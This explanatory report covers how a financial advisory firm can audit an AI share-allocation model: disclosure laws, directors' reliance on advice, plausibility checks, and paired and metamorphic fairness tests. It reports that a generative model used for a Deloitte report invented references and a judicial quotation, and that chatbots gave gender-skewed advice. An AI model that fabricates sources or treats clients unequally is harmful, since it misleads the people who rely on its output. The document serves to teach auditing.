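The vendor might disclose that 2 percent of the people in the test were over 75 but withhold the model's accuracy for that group. The firm could then calculate only the lowest and highest accuracy it could expect. If the model was wrong about everyone over 75 in the test, it must have been right about 96.9 percent of the others, and its accuracy at the firm would be about 68 percent. If it was right about all of them, its accuracy at the firm would be about 96 percent. That range is too wide for a sensible buyer to accept, and it shows how little the firm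 can learn from a headline figure about a group barely represented in the test.

The firm should also ask what share of the training data came from people over 75. Too few records from this group is a likely cause of the poor result, and the vendor might be able to fix it by adding more. Another possible cause is that an unexpected need for care may be hard to predict.

### California's law and the xAI case

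The California law that xAI is challenging, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics that developers must cover in summaries on their websites. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and say when the data were collected, roughly how many data points there are and, for labelled data, what types of labels were used. They must also disclose whether the data include personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether they used synthetic (AI-generated) data. The list does not include which population the data describe, what gaps the data are known to have or how accurate they are.

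An earlier draft of California's AB 2013 called for a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced that with a "high-level summary" because a developer's selection of datasets might be proprietary. The law still has no exception for trade secrets. It also has no penalties of its own, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

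Institutions may also have duties under the law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that build their own generative systems, or substantially modify someone else's, to check whether it covers them. A bank that retrains a vendor's chatbot and offers it to Californian customers might have to publish a summary.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief disclosure of its own the next day. It argued that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and since a Supreme Court decision of 1984 trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that forced disclosure would amount to outright seizure. Failing that, it argued that the law damages the value of its secrets so badly that it still counts as a taking. Courts decide the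 latter kind of claim by weighing the economic harm, the public purpose and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

Hattingh knew of nobody who had won a claim that trade secrets had been seized outright. The other argument is more conventional. It is somewhat stronger because the law applies retroactively to models released since 2022, and a developer cannot withdraw from a market it has already served.

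Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 (full account in PPC Land, 2026). He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but the property claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified a particular secret. The company conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Its argument that the law compels speech was stronger. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, but an injunction requires a likelihood. He was not persuaded that the word "dataset" was too vague, since xAI had used it throughout its own filing.

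On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial description of its data sources could show rivals which data to collect. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeals court rules, according to Popular AI, but developers must still publish their summaries.

xAI has a point about partial accounts. A rival who learned which company had sold a vendor its best records could phone that company the next morning. But its competitors have complied with much vaguer statements, and if California accepts those, xAI would probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more, as Sokhansanj argues.

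### The European template and its allowance for secrets

Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models have to publish a summary of what they trained each model on. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Anyone can read the summary, unlike the Annex IV documentation, which is confidential. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Union's AI Office could start enforcing it a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

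The European Commission wrote the template that providers must fill in. It wanted the summaries to help copyright holders, and to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are. To protect trade secrets, it required different levels of detail for different types of source. Providers must name large public datasets. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need to disclose little more than that licences exist and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. They can describe other private datasets in general terms unless the public already knows about them. They never have to reveal how much of the training data came from each source, and they give the total size only by ticking one of three very broad ranges.

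The treatment of websites is less clear. The main text of the Commission's notice calls for a summary "in a summarised narrative form", but a footnote calls for a list of the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, also found it unclear whether the 10 percent applied to each type of content or to all content combined, and warned that vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

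Neither law would cover the share model if it is an ordinary statistical model, because AB 2013 applies only to generative AI and the European duty applies only to general-purpose models. The firm would benefit only if the vendor had built its product on a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the summary would then describe that underlying model, not what the vendor added.

### Source attributes in American health software

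American hospitals have a rule that comes much closer to what users need. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued it in January 2024 for developers of certified electronic health record software. Under the rule, known as HTI-1, a developer that supplies a tool for making predictions about patients must give the software's users 31 "source attributes", or facts about how the tool was made and how well it works. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the criteria for including people in the training data, how well those people represent different groups, and how relevant the data are to the setting where doctors will use the tool. Other attributes cover test results, fairness and the schedule for updates.

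Only users need to see this information, not the general public, so rivals have less opportunity to exploit it. The rule does not require a company to provide the attributes if it sells its tool directly to a hospital, outside the record software. For some items, including tests on outside data, a developer may answer that no information is available. That answer is still useful because the hospital then knows to run its own test.

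In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. A hospital buying software should check whether the requirements still apply to its vendor, and should write the attributes it needs into the contract either way. An advisory firm could use most of the list too, since little of it is specific to medicine.

### What the published summaries are good for

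OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European template, is several pages long and covers one model. The table compares them on the facts a user needs.

| Fact | California summary | European summary for GPT-6 Astra |
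|---|---|---|
| Source | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data | Similar groups; names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but no websites or private datasets |
| Period | Collection since about 2018, and continuing | Crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026; latest data from 6 August 2026 |
| Population | Nothing | Languages only, with "strong English coverage" |
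| Labels | Nothing specific | Professionals created examples of office work; no account of how anyone judged the answers |
| Gaps | Nothing | Synthetic data for unnamed areas where real data are scarce |

The starting dates do not match. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so March 2013 may refer to web pages someone else had archived, but neither document explains it. A buyer could reasonably ask the company about it.

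OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of the most relevant domain names requested in the template. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider named the specific websites it crawls. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not state which version, although the archive changes with each release. Some providers used phrases such as "may use" about filtering illegal content, so it is unclear whether they filtered any. The lab graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found, and the averages were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

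Better summaries exist. Blankvoort and colleagues developed the grading method, which has 242 criteria, and in January 2026 tried it on the five documents they could find. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F, though it was not labelled as an official summary. Microsoft answered the document's question about whether public data had gone into training by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

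These grades measure how well a provider filled in the template. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little detail about licensed data. Apertus, an open project, shows that a detailed summary is feasible, but a commercial vendor could fairly reply that open projects have fewer secrets to protect.

Full lists of websites might not help buyers choose between models anyway. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* predicted that the lists would be almost identical, because the big developers all train on nearly everything publicly available. The size ranges are no more informative, because they often group very different models together, as Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so providers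 that used 11 trillion and 100 trillion would report the same range.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the xAI case, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and says that financial advisers, among others, need the summaries. But the summaries are less informative than food labels, which name the ingredients and list them in order of weight. OpenAI, for example, names few of its sources and gives no proportions.

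A firm can still learn something from these disclosures. If pension rules changed in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could not have learned the new rules from data that ended in August, so an adviser would have to supply them. OpenAI also discloses that it may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT, depending on their settings, which is reason enough to stop advisers from pasting client files into personal accounts. But the second firm would not have learned from California's twelve topics or the European template that only 2 percent of the people in the vendor's test were over 75. It would have to get that figure from the vendor, or count the model's mistakes among its own clients.

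## Checking a single recommendation for plausibility

Even when every input is correct, the share model may recommend a percentage that does not suit the client. The adviser cannot redo the calculation but must still decide whether to pass the figure on. Company directors have long had a similar problem, because they act on opinions from lawyers and accountants that they could not have written themselves. When the advice turns out to be wrong, courts decide whether the directors were entitled to rely on it. The rules courts apply bind directors rather than financial advisers, but the firm can use the same method.

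### The ISION judgment

On 20 September 2011 the German Federal Court of Justice ruled on a capital increase at the internet company ISION (case II ZR 234/09). The executive board had raised the money in a way the courts declared illegal. The idea came from a partner in the law firm working on the transaction, who also sat on the supervisory board that oversees the executives. The executives argued that they had relied on the partner and the firm in good faith. The court rejected this defence, as the Frankfurt law professor Katja Langenbucher recounts in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024). The executives bore the risk of getting the law wrong, even though they were not legal experts.

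Advice can still protect a director from liability. *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?* (Strohn, 2012) sets out the court's conditions. The director must give the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents. The adviser must be independent and qualified on the specific question, so a specialist in tenancy law does not qualify to advise on a difficult point of company law. The director must then carefully check that the answer is plausible. A director who does all this is not liable, even if the advice was wrong. In an earlier case, the same court dismissed a claim against a managing director who kept making payments in reliance on an auditor's mistaken finding that the company was not insolvent.

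Strohn calls the plausibility check the most problematic of these conditions and finds it easier to describe the opinions that fail. An opinion is implausible if it contradicts itself, shows no sign that its author considered the leading judgments, is visibly superficial, or favours one of several competing interests without giving a reason. The director has to read the opinion thoroughly and ask whether it makes sense to a layperson. If it runs to several hundred pages, the director must ask for a summary. The check is meant to stop directors from hiding behind an opinion that somebody wrote to please them.

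For the share model, the condition of full information means complete inputs. A competent lawyer who notices a missing document will ask for it, but the model may produce a percentage even with a field left blank. The condition of independence is harder to apply to the model. Strohn argues that the person who drew up a proposal cannot also be the independent check on it, because that person will try to show that the work was sound. By the same reasoning, the vendor's assurance that 80 percent is a good answer gives little additional reason to trust it.

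### Directors in Australia and the United Kingdom

Directors have less to prove in Australia than in Germany, where they must show that the conditions were met. Under section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable if the director relied on it in good faith and after "an independent assessment". The director must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the employee who gave the advice is reliable and competent, or that the question falls within the professional adviser's expertise. Anyone suing the director can still try to prove that the reliance was unreasonable.

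In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (2026) lists the questions that courts have considered in cases about advisers: whether the director had any reason to doubt the advice, whether the adviser was fit for the task, whether the director asked all reasonable questions, and whether the director could have been expected to form a personal view. The article applies the same questions to AI by analogy. A director has no reasonable basis for relying on a tool that was not designed for the decision. The check on each client's advice therefore includes the vendor's statement of intended use, which the firm asked for before signing.

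*Directors checked their duties twice*, by the Australian law firm McCullough Robertson, advises boards that receive AI-supported reports to satisfy themselves that the outputs are plausible, consistent with each other and not contradicted by other available information. It also recommends that managers compare the outputs with historical data, industry norms and human judgment where appropriate.

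### Whether a model can be an adviser

One objection is that a model is not an adviser in law. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, argues that section 189 requires the expert to be a person who gave or prepared the advice. A director who takes advice straight from a chatbot therefore does not get the section's presumption. Directors also cannot formally delegate a decision to a model, because the Act allows them to delegate only to persons.

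When an employee or outside expert uses AI to prepare advice, Bell suggests that the director may also have to believe that person is competent to use AI responsibly. Boards would be prudent to make managers say whether they used AI, how they obtained the information and what they did to verify it. Bell also asks how a director can assess advice independently when nobody knows the data or reasoning behind it, but does not answer.

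In Germany, Dubovitskaya and Buchholz concluded in 2023 that directors may not use a model whose predictions nobody can explain, because no human can check them. Langenbucher (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands*, replies that ISION never required directors to redo the lawyers' work, which they lacked the expertise to do. The board had to compare the lawyer's result with its own market knowledge and experience, and it can do the same with a prediction. An explanation is necessary only in particular cases, such as when a bank has to show how it measured a risk, or when its lending may discriminate.

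Langenbucher does think the method needs adapting, because a director cannot talk a doubt through with a model as with a lawyer. The director should instead ask about the data: whether anything has changed since the vendor collected them, whether they fit the company's part of the market, and whether anyone verified them. A year later, in *AI Judgment Rules* (2024), Langenbucher put more weight on the differences between AI and human experts. That paper concludes that the stricter rules on outside experts fit AI poorly, especially when nobody can see how a model works, but also warns that tight regulation would take a powerful tool away from boards.

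The objection is a good reason not to count on legal protection, but the check is still worth doing. A recommendation that would cost the client more than they can afford to lose is wrong whether the law regards the model as an expert, an employee or a calculator. Refusing to use models may not be safe either. Bell discusses several writers who expect that directors will sometimes need to consult AI to count as well informed, although he doubts that boards must search every source that AI could make available.

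### The check in order

The adviser can work through the check in eight steps:

1. Confirm that the logged inputs match the client's file.
2. Calculate from the facts which answers the client's situation rules out.
3. Compare the recommendation with a simple rule that does not depend on the model.
4. Write down which way the output should move if one input changes, then change that input.
5. Look for evidence that the advice is wrong.
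6. Open every source that the advice cites.
7. Record the results and the reasons.
8. Accept the advice, correct it or escalate it.

Following this order saves work because the later steps are pointless if an input is wrong and the recommendation is based on facts that don't describe the client. The calculated bounds come before the simple rule because they can show that a recommendation is wrong, while the rule can only show that it is unusual.

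### A client who needs €60,000 in two years

Another of the firm's clients is 55 and has savings of €200,000. The client needs €60,000 of this in two years to help a daughter buy a flat, and cannot bear to lose more than €30,000. The model recommends 80 percent in shares. The adviser checks the log and finds that the savings, the date and the loss limit were all entered correctly.

Money that the client needs in two years should not be in shares, which may not recover from a crash in time. That leaves at most €140,000 for shares:

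(200,000 − 60,000) / 200,000 = 70%.

The loss limit gives another bound. The firm plans for a 40 percent fall in share prices and assumes that the rest of the savings hold their value. If *s* is the proportion in shares, a crash costs the client 0.40 × *s* × €200,000. To keep that at or below €30,000,

*s* ≤ 30,000 / (0.40 × 200,000) = 37.5%.

The recommendation has to respect both bounds, so the lower one decides.

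| In shares | Amount in shares | Amount outside shares | Loss if shares fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the model) | €160,000 | €40,000 | €64,000 |
| 70% (cash bound) | €140,000 | €60,000 | €56,000 |
| 37.5% (loss bound) | €75,000 | €125,000 | €30,000 |

At 80 percent, the client could lose more than twice the limit. The client would also have only €40,000 outside shares, and would have to raise the other €20,000 by selling shares that were worth €33,333 before the crash.

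The adviser should know how much both bounds depend on their assumptions. The loss bound would be 50 percent if the firm planned for a 30 percent fall in shares, and 30 percent if it planned for a 50 percent fall. An 80 percent allocation to shares would stay within the loss limit only if shares never fell by more than 30,000 / 160,000, or 18.75 percent. American shares fell by about a third in early 2020 and by more than half between 2007 and 2009, so no reasonable assumption about crashes would bring the recommendation within the limit.

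For the simple rule, the adviser could use the old rule of thumb that the percentage in shares should be 100 minus the client's age. Here it gives 45 percent, 35 points below the model's figure. The rule ignores the loss limit, which 45 percent would also break, with a possible loss of €36,000. It is useful for spotting large gaps but should not replace the advice. The firm should decide in advance how large a gap needs an explanation, say 20 points, because an adviser who has already seen the model's 80 percent can easily justify accepting a larger gap. Asking a colleague to work out a percentage without seeing the model's figure gives a better comparison but costs more.

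### When the output does not change

The adviser next tests whether the withdrawal date affects the recommendation. If the client needed the €60,000 in fifteen years instead of two, shares would have much longer to recover from a crash. The adviser writes down that the recommended percentage in shares should rise or stay the same, then changes only the date and reruns the case on the same version of the model. The answer is still 80 percent.

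The recommendation may stay the same even if the model uses the date. The vendor may have capped recommendations at 80 percent, so a longer horizon cannot raise this one. The model may round its answers to broad bands, which would hide a modest change. Or a fault in the firm's software may have kept the new date from reaching the model, which the log would show.

Sometimes an unchanged output is correct. If the model had recommended 37.5 percent because of the loss limit, the percentage should have stayed the same, since a later withdrawal date would not have relaxed that limit. The adviser therefore learns more by changing an input in the direction that ought to force the percentage down. If the client needed €150,000 in two years, the cash bound would fall to 25 percent. If the client could bear to lose only €10,000, the loss bound would fall to 12.5 percent. If the model still recommends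 80 percent in both cases, two facts that should decide the answer have no visible effect on it.

Suppose instead that the tighter loss limit brings the recommendation down to 60 percent. The limit then has some effect, but much too little, because a portfolio with 60 percent in shares stays within the €10,000 loss limit only if shares fall by no more than about 8 percent. The firm can ask the vendor how large a crash the model allows for.

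A generative model can give different answers to the same question, so the adviser should run the original case several times before drawing conclusions from a change in the answer. A few runs are enough to raise a suspicion about one client's advice, but finding out how the model treats clients in general requires a planned test over many cases.

### Looking for evidence against the advice

By now the adviser has good reason to think that 80 percent is wrong, and should look for facts that would make it right, which would take one phone call to the client. If the client had another €100,000 in a savings account that the firm did not know about, the €60,000 could come from there and the cash bound would disappear, but the loss bound would remain. If the client had misread the questionnaire and meant a loss of 30 percent, the loss limit would be €60,000 and the loss bound 75 percent, so the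 recommendation would still be too high. The recommendation would begin to look defensible only if both were true and the client could also bear a slightly larger loss.

When the advice looks reasonable, the adviser should instead look for reasons 35 percent could be wrong for this client, such as high-interest debts that the savings could pay off, or a job in the same industry as most of the shares.

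The firm should also forbid advisers to rerun a case until they get the answer they want. According to Langenbucher, choosing a model, trimming the data or phrasing the question to produce a desired result is like shopping around for a friendly legal opinion, and just as impermissible. If an adviser runs a case four times and uses one answer, the record should contain all four answers.

### Opening the sources: the Deloitte report

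The share model produces only a percentage, but many generative tools produce pages of text with footnotes. A reader can check each footnote without access to the model.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor there with a book that did not exist, with a title outside the professor's field. Rudge went on to find about twenty errors, including references to nonexistent academic work and an invented quotation from a judge. In October the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used a generative AI model from OpenAI. Deloitte agreed to repay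 the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The sixth step, opening the sources, would have caught these errors. The check has to go further than confirming that a source exists. The invented quotation was attributed to a real court case, so someone had to search the judgment for the words. The reader should also check that the source supports the sentence citing it and is still current, since a genuine article on tax rules may predate the latest change.

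Checking a sample of the references could have revealed a problem, but it could not have shown that the whole report was sound. The original listed 141 references and the corrected version 127. If 14 of the 141 were bad, a reader who checked ten at random would have had about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one, and checking twenty would have raised that to about 90 percent. Checking all 141 at five minutes each would have taken less than twelve hours, which is not much for a report at that price. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who did not check their citations.

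Rudge's first clue came from his knowledge of the professor's field, not from a systematic check. He saw that the title did not fit. ISION requires something similar of directors, who are supposed to notice when an expert's answer conflicts with what they already know. But Rudge happened to know the field, and an official who didn't would have had to look for the book to discover that it was missing.

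The recommendations survived, but this is less reassuring than the department made it sound. If a recommendation stays the same after its author removes some of the supporting evidence, that evidence may not have mattered much, and a buyer can fairly ask what the recommendation was based on.

### Recording the result and deciding

Strohn advises directors to write down how they checked an opinion and why they found it plausible, because they may have to prove it in court. The record has to contain facts that a judge can examine. For the client with €200,000, it fits on one page and has to include the model version, the inputs, the two bounds with the assumed 40 percent crash, the prediction the adviser made before changing the date, every output and the client's answers on the phone.

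A note reading "Reviewed and found plausible" would not be enough. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, warn that the Act's documentation duties could turn oversight into a ritual in which paperwork replaces judgment. They argue that courts should defer to directors only where AI informs human judgment and does not replace it. The same sentence under 20,000 recommendations would be strong evidence that AI had replaced human judgment.

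The adviser can accept a recommendation that falls within the bounds, roughly agrees with the simple rule or has a documented reason for differing, and changes sensibly when an input changes. The adviser can correct it if they know what went wrong and have the authority to set another figure. They should escalate it if the cause is unknown or could affect other clients.

In the example, the adviser should do both. The adviser can recommend 35 percent today, after checking that it also suits the client in other respects. The client would then lose €28,000 in a 40 percent crash, which is within the limit. The adviser should also report the case to the compliance department, because a model that breaks a stated loss limit for one client has probably done so for others.

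Fully checking 20,000 recommendations a year at twenty minutes each would take almost 6,700 hours, or the work of about four full-time employees. Ordinary software can calculate the two bounds for every client at almost no cost and stop any recommendation that exceeds them. Advisers can then spend their time on the stopped recommendations, on clients whom a mistake would hurt most, and on a random sample of the rest. The firm needs the sample to find bad recommendations that stay within the bounds.

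### What gets past the check

Plausible advice can still be wrong. For the client with €200,000, the bounds rule out anything above 37.5 percent, but they don't show whether 35, 20 or 5 percent would be best. If the client owes €50,000 on a loan at 9 percent interest, the best advice may be to repay it before buying any shares, and checking only the percentage won't reveal this.

A hypothetical example shows how many unsuitable recommendations the check can miss. Suppose that one in twelve of the firm's 20,000 recommendations is unsuitable, the rate its senior advisers found, and that the check flags 60 percent of the unsuitable recommendations and, by mistake, 5 percent of the suitable ones. It would flag about 1,000 unsuitable and 917 suitable recommendations. Another 667 unsuitable ones would pass, or about one in 27 of all that pass. A client whose advice passed would face less than half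 the original risk of unsuitable advice.

People who know a subject well can still miss wrong advice. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. Those who saw chatbot suggestions with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for those who saw suggestions without the errors. The doctors were free to disregard the chatbot. The trial was small and is weak evidence about financial advisers, but it is a reason to do the arithmetic before looking at the model's answer rather than rely on a feeling that something is off.

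The check can also reject good advice because it looks odd. A recommendation of 5 percent in shares for a client of 30 is 65 points below the rule of thumb, yet it may be right for someone who will buy a house next spring. The client's file explains the gap in this case, but sometimes nothing in the file will, because a model can pick up patterns that people have missed. Langenbucher imagines a model that predicts the success of a stock market flotation partly from the number of coffee shops around the exchange. The link could be a coincidence in the data or a real signal of something else, and a director using common sense would reject it either way. So an odd result should lead to escalation more often than to an automatic override. However, no hidden pattern can justify a recommendation that breaks a limit the client set.

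Asking a second model is an easy check, but its agreement is weaker evidence if the two models tend to be wrong in the same cases. If each model were wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 1 percent. If the second model were also wrong in half of the cases that the first got wrong, both would be wrong in 5 percent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

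A second model is therefore more useful when its answer differs from the first, because the adviser then has a specific point to investigate. If its answer is also that 80 percent is fine, the client could still lose €64,000 in a crash.

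## Testing the model through its answers

To find out how often the share model is wrong, or whether it treats some clients worse than others, the firm has to send it many planned cases and compare the answers, or check what happened to clients the firm has already advised. The firm needs only black-box access to run the planned cases, and it can review past clients from its own files.

### Changing one attribute

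Suppose the vendor adds a feature that picks a fund for each client, and some of the funds charge high fees. To find out whether the model steers women into these funds more often than men, the firm runs each of 500 client profiles through it twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with everything else the same. Social scientists have long tested employers this way. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe a 2004 study in which fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

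For example, the model might pick the same kind of fund for both profiles in 460 of the firm's 500 pairs, the high-fee fund for only the woman in 29, and the high-fee fund for only the man in 11. If gender had no systematic effect, the 40 pairs that differ should split like 40 coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.6 percent of the time. Across the 500 pairs, women get 18 more high-fee recommendations than men, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. If half of the firm's 20,000 yearly recommendations went to women, that would mean about 360 extra high-fee recommendations a year.

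If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, even one pair of differing answers proves that gender affected the recommendation for that profile, because nothing else in the input changed. The firm needs the other pairs to learn how often gender affects the recommendation and in which direction. It still won't know which of the two answers was right. Researchers at the University of Georgia found in 2026 that chatbots' financial advice varied with the gender and race of the person in the scenario but wasn't necessarily incorrect, according to the university's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*.

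A paired test can also miss most of a gap between groups. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied the advice OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave in response to prompts written by ordinary people, and found that it recommended more shares to men than to women. When they attached gender labels at random to otherwise identical prompts, the label accounted for one-third of the gap. The other two-thirds came from differences in what men and women wrote. According to MIT Sloan, the differences in investment advice compounded over a working life into roughly $50,000, or 4 percent, less wealth for women at age 60.

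A firm that changed only the label would have found a third of that gap. It would have to compare its real clients to find the rest, which may be fair, since women may have described different circumstances or wishes. The same study found that following the advice would move most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends, so a model can improve on people's own decisions and still treat them unequally.

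Careless changes to a profile produce clients who could not exist. If an auditor takes a profile that mentions a pregnancy and changes only the gender, or makes a client 30 without shortening a 35-year employment history, the firm learns little about real people from the model's answer. It is safer to start from real files, alter the identifying details and have an adviser read a sample of the pairs.

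### Rules the answers must obey

Software engineers use metamorphic tests when nobody knows the right answer to a case but they know how the answers to two cases should relate. The adviser ran one by moving the withdrawal date for the client with €200,000. With query access, the firm can run hundreds of these tests and use ordinary software to count how often the answers violate the expected relation.

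| Change to the profile | Rule for the percentage in shares |
|---|---|
| The client can bear a smaller loss | It must not rise |
| The client needs the money sooner | It must not rise |
| The same facts arrive in a different order | It must stay the same |
| The client is one year older | It must not move by more than five points |

The last rule is a version of what Cen and Alur call individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. If *d* is the difference between two clients and *D* is the difference between their recommendations, the rule is *D* ≤ *L* × *d*. Here *d* is in years of age and *L* is five percentage points per year. The firm has to choose *L* itself. It should also leave out any rule that a good adviser would sometimes break.

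A confirmed violation proves that the model broke the rule for that profile. A clean result proves less than people tend to think. Suppose the firm draws 300 clients at random, applies one rule to each and finds no violations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The firm can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1 percent. But 1 percent of 20,000 recommendations a year is 200 bad ones. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so the firm would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower it to 0.1 percent, or 20 bad recommendations a year.

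This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the test clients resemble the firm's own. Making ten changes to each of 30 clients also gives 300 tests, but they cover only 30 people, so up to about 10 percent of the firm's clients could still have a problem. If the auditor invents clients with ages spread evenly from 18 to 90, the 1 percent applies to that invented population, not to the firm's clients.

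A model that recommended 40 percent to everybody would satisfy every rule in the table and pass every paired test. So the firm also needs cases where the answer has to change, such as the adviser's tighter loss limit, and should check every answer against the cash and loss bounds.

The size of a change can matter as much as its direction. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven language models from five companies on 800 real household profiles, changing only the answer to a question about willingness to take risks. In an American survey, 41 percent of households gave a different answer to this question two years later. The models still gave the answer a lot of weight. Their recommendations changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they would have if the models had used a standard statistical method to discount the answer for its unreliability.

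One fix, telling the model that the answer is unreliable, made some models' recommendations steadier, but those models then put more weight on age and moved cautious clients towards a middling allocation. For clients unwilling to take any risk, the recommended allocation to shares was 22 percent instead of 4. The firm should therefore rerun all its tests after the vendor repairs a fault, not just the one that failed.

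### Comparing groups

Paired tests can't detect unequal treatment that works through other facts, such as part-time work or a postcode. For this the firm compares the recommendations that real groups of clients received. Suppose the model recommends high-fee funds to 20 percent of men and 25 percent of women. The number of clients the firm needs in each group to detect this gap is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

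= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, meaning the firm accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. If half its clients are women, the firm advises that many people in about six weeks. To detect a gap half as large (20 versus 22.5 percent), it would need about 4,200 people in each group.

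A small sample can make an unfair model look fair. With 200 clients in each group, the firm would have only about a 22 percent chance of detecting the five-point gap. If it found 21 percent for women and 20 percent for men, the data would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from 7 points in the women's favour to 9 points against them.

Whether the model passes then depends on whether the firm presumed that it complies. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, it passes unless someone proves otherwise, and the vendor has no reason to help. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the vendor has to show that any gap is within the tolerance, and so has a reason to supply more data. The firm pays for the model, so it can reasonably ask the vendor to show this. With enough clients, even a trivial gap becomes statistically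 significant, so the firm should set the tolerance, say three points, before anyone sees the results.

A real gap may also have an explanation. Suppose the model recommends high-fee funds to 30 percent of clients with small savings and 10 percent of those with large savings, regardless of gender. If three-quarters of the women and half of the men have small savings, the overall rates are

women: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%

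men: 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 10% = 20%.

The gap disappears once the firm compares clients with similar savings. That explains the gap but doesn't justify it, so the firm would still have to ask why people with the least money get the most expensive funds.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If the model treats every group alike and the firm makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be statistically significant. The simplest correction is to divide 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which sets the threshold for each at 0.25 percent, but the firm then needs nearly twice as many clients per group to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. The firm may do better to name two or three important comparisons in advance and check any other surprising gaps on next quarter's clients before relying on them.

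Where the right answers are known, the auditor can compare accuracy instead. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) reports that Danaé Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania asked chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law in the 50 American states and compared the answers with the actual law. Average accuracy was about 78 percent, but it ranged from 44 percent in North Dakota to 99 percent in Vermont and was lower in states with more restrictions. The average alone would not have shown that people got the worst information in the states where a mistake was most likely to get them into legal trouble.

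### What happened to past clients

Outcomes analysis is slow for the share model, because it may take years to find out whether 70 percent was good advice. It can also mislead, because a client with a reckless allocation may make money when the market rises. The firm should therefore choose outcomes that show up sooner and reflect the quality of the advice, such as losses beyond a client's stated limit, panic selling or complaints that the firm upheld. It should include clients who have left, because they may have left over bad advice.

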